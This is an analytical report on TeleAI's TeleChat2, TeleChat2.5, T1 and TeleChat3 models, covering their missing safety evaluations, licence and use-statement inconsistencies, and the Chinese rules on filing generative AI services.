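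The TruthfulQA scores don't show how truthful the released models are, because Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark only on base models. Fine-tuning could have made the chat models more truthful or less so. TeleChat2.5 and T1 also went through a second round of pretraining, so they were not fine-tuned from the exact models tested. Truthfulness is only one part of safety, since a perfectly truthful model could still give accurate instructions for making a poison.

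In 2024, He and colleagues had tested factual accuracy in a different way. They took questions from a 2020 Chinese competition on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a person and a birthplace. On its own, TeleChat answered 19% of the questions correctly. The team then added a lookup step:

1. A program searched the graph for entries whose names resembled words in the question.
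2. From each entry it followed links at random, collecting chains of connected facts.
3. It ranked the chains by their relevance to the question and put the top ten in the prompt.

Accuracy rose from 19% without the graph to 69% with it. This is strong evidence that looking facts up helps, but a user who downloads the model without the graph doesn't get that improvement. It is unclear why the system still failed on 31% of the questions. The program may have missed the fact that was needed, or TeleChat may have ignored it. Wang and colleagues report no similar test for the newer models.

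### The missing safety tests

Wang and colleagues give no results on harmful requests, refusals, bias, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) or dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Their 2025 report therefore doesn't show how well TeleAI's safety training worked. The 2024 paper by He and colleagues didn't include a safety benchmark either. Its appendix on safety has only the two sample conversations about drugs and the noisy child, with no scores.

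Suitable tests in Chinese already existed. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (February 2025) covers DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the models TeleAI chose for comparison. Its benchmark covers five areas: discriminatory content, content that goes against accepted values, commercial misconduct, infringements of other people's rights, and the security needs of particular kinds of service. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise risky content. Other questions are themselves risky, and a good model should decline them and steer the user towards something better.

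High scores in mathematics or tool use would not show how well a model tells safe content from unsafe content. An earlier benchmark, *ChineseSafe* (2024), measures this, and its results show why a safety test has to look for two opposite mistakes. DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat recognised 98% of the safe content but caught only 38% of the unsafe content, so as a filter it would let a lot of harmful material through. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat caught 97% of the unsafe content but recognised only 30% of the safe content, and would block most harmless material. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 68% and 64%, which shows that a single safety score can hide the difference.

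*ChineseSafe* names eleven families of open models that it tested, and TeleChat is not one of them. Searches of arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, found no outside safety test of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 or T1, though one may exist elsewhere, particularly in Chinese. In December 2025, TeleAI researchers published a large safety benchmark, *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well 14 models, all from other developers, resist jailbreaks.

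## On what terms were the models released?

TeleAI released TeleChat2-115B about nine months before the technical report. The file list on TeleAI's *TeleChat2-115B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, dates the weights to about October 2024, around the time TeleAI announced that it had trained the model on Chinese chips. TeleChat2.5 and T1 followed in 2025, and the report came out that July with download links for all three model lines.

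The exact release months of TeleChat2.5 and T1 are uncertain. The European Open Source AI Index dates TeleChat2.5 to April 2025, but the entry is unreliable in places. It describes TeleChat2.5 as a reasoning model, which fits T1 better, and its link for the training code leads to Alibaba's Qwen3. TeleAI's model card for TeleChat2.5 compares it with Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released at the end of April. So TeleChat2.5 came out in the last days of April or later, unless TeleAI added the comparison afterwards. T1 was available by July.

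### What TeleAI published and what it kept

Wang and colleagues released the finished chat models in both sizes on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site. They also promise "the full codebase" on GitHub, with tools for fine-tuning, deployment and quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. According to the index, however, the TeleChat2.5 repository consists only of a README file, with sparse code and some fine-tuning examples.

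TeleAI gives TeleChat2 users more help. Its guide to running the models on Huawei hardware provides configuration files, scripts for converting the weights between formats, and a fine-tuning dataset from a China Telecom company. It is unclear whether the released chat models were trained on this dataset or whether it is only practice material. The only entry TeleAI prints is a customer's question about phone cards.

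According to the guide, the 115B model needs at least 8 Huawei processors to run and 64 for full fine-tuning, while the 35B model runs on 2. TeleAI's example for TeleChat2.5-115B splits the model across 4 GPUs. A small company or a well-equipped university laboratory could therefore run even the largest model.

TeleAI did not release the base models or the pretraining data. With TeleBase2, researchers could have compared the model before and after fine-tuning to see how much the safety examples changed its behaviour. Withholding it has some safety benefit, because a base model has not been trained to refuse requests, but the benefit is small because people can remove the chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

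In 2024, TeleAI released a terabyte of its pretraining text, but it released no such sample of TeleChat2's pretraining data. A copy of the first TeleChat's README on Proginn, a Chinese site for developers, describes the text as about 270 million Chinese texts from web pages, books and official media, which compress to 480 gigabytes. In its workshop paper, TeleAI says the collection has more than 160 billion tokens, about 13% of the total it reports there for the 12B model.

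### The licences

The terms became less clear with each generation.

| Line | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| First TeleChat | TeleChat Model Community License | Allowed after TeleAI approves an application |
| TeleChat2 | Apache 2.0 on Hugging Face, but the community licence on GitHub | Free under Apache 2.0, by application under the community licence |
| TeleChat2.5 | None on the model card | No written permission |
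| T1 | None in the README | No written permission |

Companies that wanted to use the first TeleChat commercially had to email an application to TeleAI. The permission was worldwide and non-exclusive, but companies could not transfer or sublicense it. TeleAI could also revoke it, so a company could lose the right to sell a product it had built on the model. CTYun also lists the community licence and the application process.

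TeleAI lists TeleChat2 under different licences on different pages. On Hugging Face, it labels both the 115B model and *TeleChat2-7B* Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material without asking, provided they keep the notices and mark the files they changed. SourcePulse, a site that summarises software projects, reports that the models are under the community licence on GitHub and that commercial users must apply.

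TeleAI may have meant Apache 2.0 for the code and the community licence for the weights, a split that other developers have used. Neither file list on Hugging Face includes a licence file that could settle the question. The contradiction makes little difference to someone studying the model, but a company should ask TeleAI before selling anything based on the model.

TeleChat2.5's card gives no licence, and Hugging Face warns that the card's metadata, which would include a licence label, is empty or missing. TeleAI had still not filled in the metadata in an August 2026 copy of the card for the 35B version. The index also lists the model as released without a licence.

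The table of contents in TeleAI's *T1*, the README for the reasoning models, lists a section called "statement, agreement, citation", the title that the first TeleChat's README used for the section with its licence. The T1 section has a statement and a citation but no agreement. TeleAI probably reused the old template and removed the licence, but it is impossible to tell whether it meant to leave the models without one.

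Copyright normally reserves all rights to the owner, so being able to download a work doesn't automatically give users the right to modify or redistribute it. Apache 2.0 grants that right in writing, and users keep it even if the developer later regrets the release. Without a licence, they have to argue that TeleAI implicitly gave permission.

They would have a reasonable case. Wang and colleagues say they released the models "to empower developers and researchers", and TeleAI's conditions of use mention derived models and internet services, which suggests it expected people to build them. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled. Even so, few companies would want to base a product on these arguments. The missing licence will probably deter careful companies more than people who never check the terms.

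### The use statement

On the model cards for TeleChat2.5 and T1, TeleAI tells users not to use the models, or any models derived from them, for activities that are illegal or endanger national or social security. It also tells them not to use the models in internet services that have not gone through a security review and been registered with Chinese regulators (备案). TeleAI disclaims liability for any problems that result from using the models, including data security issues, public-opinion risks and misuse.

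The terms are worded almost the same as those for the first TeleChat, although the newer models are far more capable. TeleAI does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, give an address for reporting misuse, or set out any penalty.

The statement may have little binding force. TeleAI only "hopes" users will follow these principles, and no licence for TeleChat2.5 or T1 makes permission depend on them. SourcePulse describes a similar statement as part of TeleChat2's community licence, but Apache 2.0 contains no such limits on use.

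Read literally, the filing condition also applies outside China. For example, it forbids a French company from offering a chatbot based on T1 to French customers without a filing, even though Chinese law would not normally require one.

### Who has to file in China?

The main rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other organisations are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, concludes in *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) that products for businesses may also be exempt.

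Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The regulator first proposed an assessment for every public service (Library of Congress, 2023), but narrowed the requirement in the final version.

A provider is any organisation or person that uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through a programming interface. If a company downloads T1 and builds a public chatbot in China, that company is the provider and has to do the filing. TeleAI would be the provider of any public service it ran itself, but uploading weights does not fit the definition well.

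Earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) make TeleAI's position less clear. Under Article 19, organisations that give technical support to deep synthesis services must also file. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) takes this to include suppliers of the underlying models. That clearly covers a supplier with a contract, but less clearly a developer whose weights a stranger has downloaded.

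The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains the procedures:

- For an algorithm filing, the company submits documents that include its own assessment of the algorithm's security. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts.
- For a large-model filing, the company applies to the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application up to the national one. The national regulator publishes a list of the models it has accepted.
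- Registration is for a public service that directly calls a model someone else has already filed, through a programming interface or by other means.

The guide does not specify which procedure applies to downloaded weights. "Other means" might include running an unchanged copy of a filed model. If the company has fine-tuned the weights, it seems more likely to need a full filing, because the regulator never assessed the altered version.

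A business that uses another company's model may still have to go through the full procedure. Mercedes-Benz built its in-car assistant on a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, but still had to complete a national filing for the assistant. It was one of 163 generative AI models in Beijing that had completed the filing by 11 November 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

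China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) also issued a national standard for the safety of these services, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025). It deals with training data, the model and the safety measures around it, and more than half of its pages cover how to carry out a safety assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025, after TeleAI had released all three lines. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes in an introduction to its translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

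TeleAI may have filed a service of its own based on these models, but this is unconfirmed, and the model cards for TeleChat2.5 and T1 give no filing number. If it did, it would have had to assess the service's safety, so unpublished test results may exist. Those results would describe the service with any filters TeleAI had added, which are not included with the downloadable weights.

### Are duties on deployers enough?

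There is a good argument for making the deployer responsible. A bank that turns T1 into a customer assistant chooses the instructions, the filters and any further training. TeleAI can't test that product in advance, and a model that is safe in one service may be unsafe in another. The Mercedes-Benz case shows that the Chinese authorities check finished products, even when the model comes from a company they already regulate. The 115B models also need expensive hardware, so many of their users will be organisations that a regulator can find.

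But the duty to file covers only public services in China. Someone who uses T1 privately to write scam messages or malicious code doesn't have to file, so nobody checks the model beforehand, though other laws may punish the result. A service abroad with no users in China doesn't have to file either. TeleAI has no way to notice if a user fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing requests, and it cannot recall the copies.

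Deployers also depend on the developer for information. TeleAI published no safety test results for these models, so every company that wants to use them has to test their safety from scratch. A large bank can afford that, but a small firm may use the model without testing it.

Filing is therefore a reasonable way to control the output of public chatbots in China, which is also the main concern of TeleAI's own safety work, but it does little to prevent private misuse. TeleAI's release probably added only modest danger, because stronger open models such as DeepSeek-R1 were already available for misuse. This reasoning depends on the models available in 2025 and doesn't show that TeleAI's later models will add as little danger.

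### TeleChat3

TeleAI released the next generation, TeleChat3, around the start of 2026. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* names two reasoning models. One has 105 billion parameters but uses 4.7 billion of them for each token, and the other is a dense 36B model. TeleAI trained them on 15 trillion tokens and put the weights, inference code and usage examples on GitHub and ModelScope. The MindSpore team confirms in a January 2026 blog post that TeleAI openly released the 36B model at the same time.

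The licence is again unclear. Liu and colleagues write in their training report that the models "are released openly to the research community", but do not name a licence. FlagRelease's *TeleChat3-36B-Thinking-mthreads-FlagOS* is a version of the 36B model for chips from the Chinese company Moore Threads. Its "License" section contains only a note on the weights' origin and a citation of the July 2025 report, which is about the previous generation.

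A volunteer-made version for Apple computers, mlx-community's *TeleChat3-36B-Thinking-bf16*, also has no licence label on its page. The conversion tool normally copies the original card's labels, so TeleAI's card probably lacked one too. Neither of these pages has a use statement, so someone who gets the model this way may never learn that TeleAI asked users of its earlier models to complete a security review and filing.

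Liu and colleagues add no safety evaluation. Their report is about training infrastructure, and its accuracy checks compare calculations across different chips and set-ups; they don't test whether the model's answers are correct. The FlagRelease card has no safety scores either. Its scores for competition mathematics and graduate-level science show that the model works about as well on Moore Threads chips as on Nvidia's.

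The TeleChat3 documents contain even less on this than the T1 README. In the README, TeleAI lists safety and hallucination among more than ten kinds of task in the last phase of T1's reinforcement learning. T1 therefore seems to have had safety training like that described on the TeleChat2.5 card, though the README includes no results for it.
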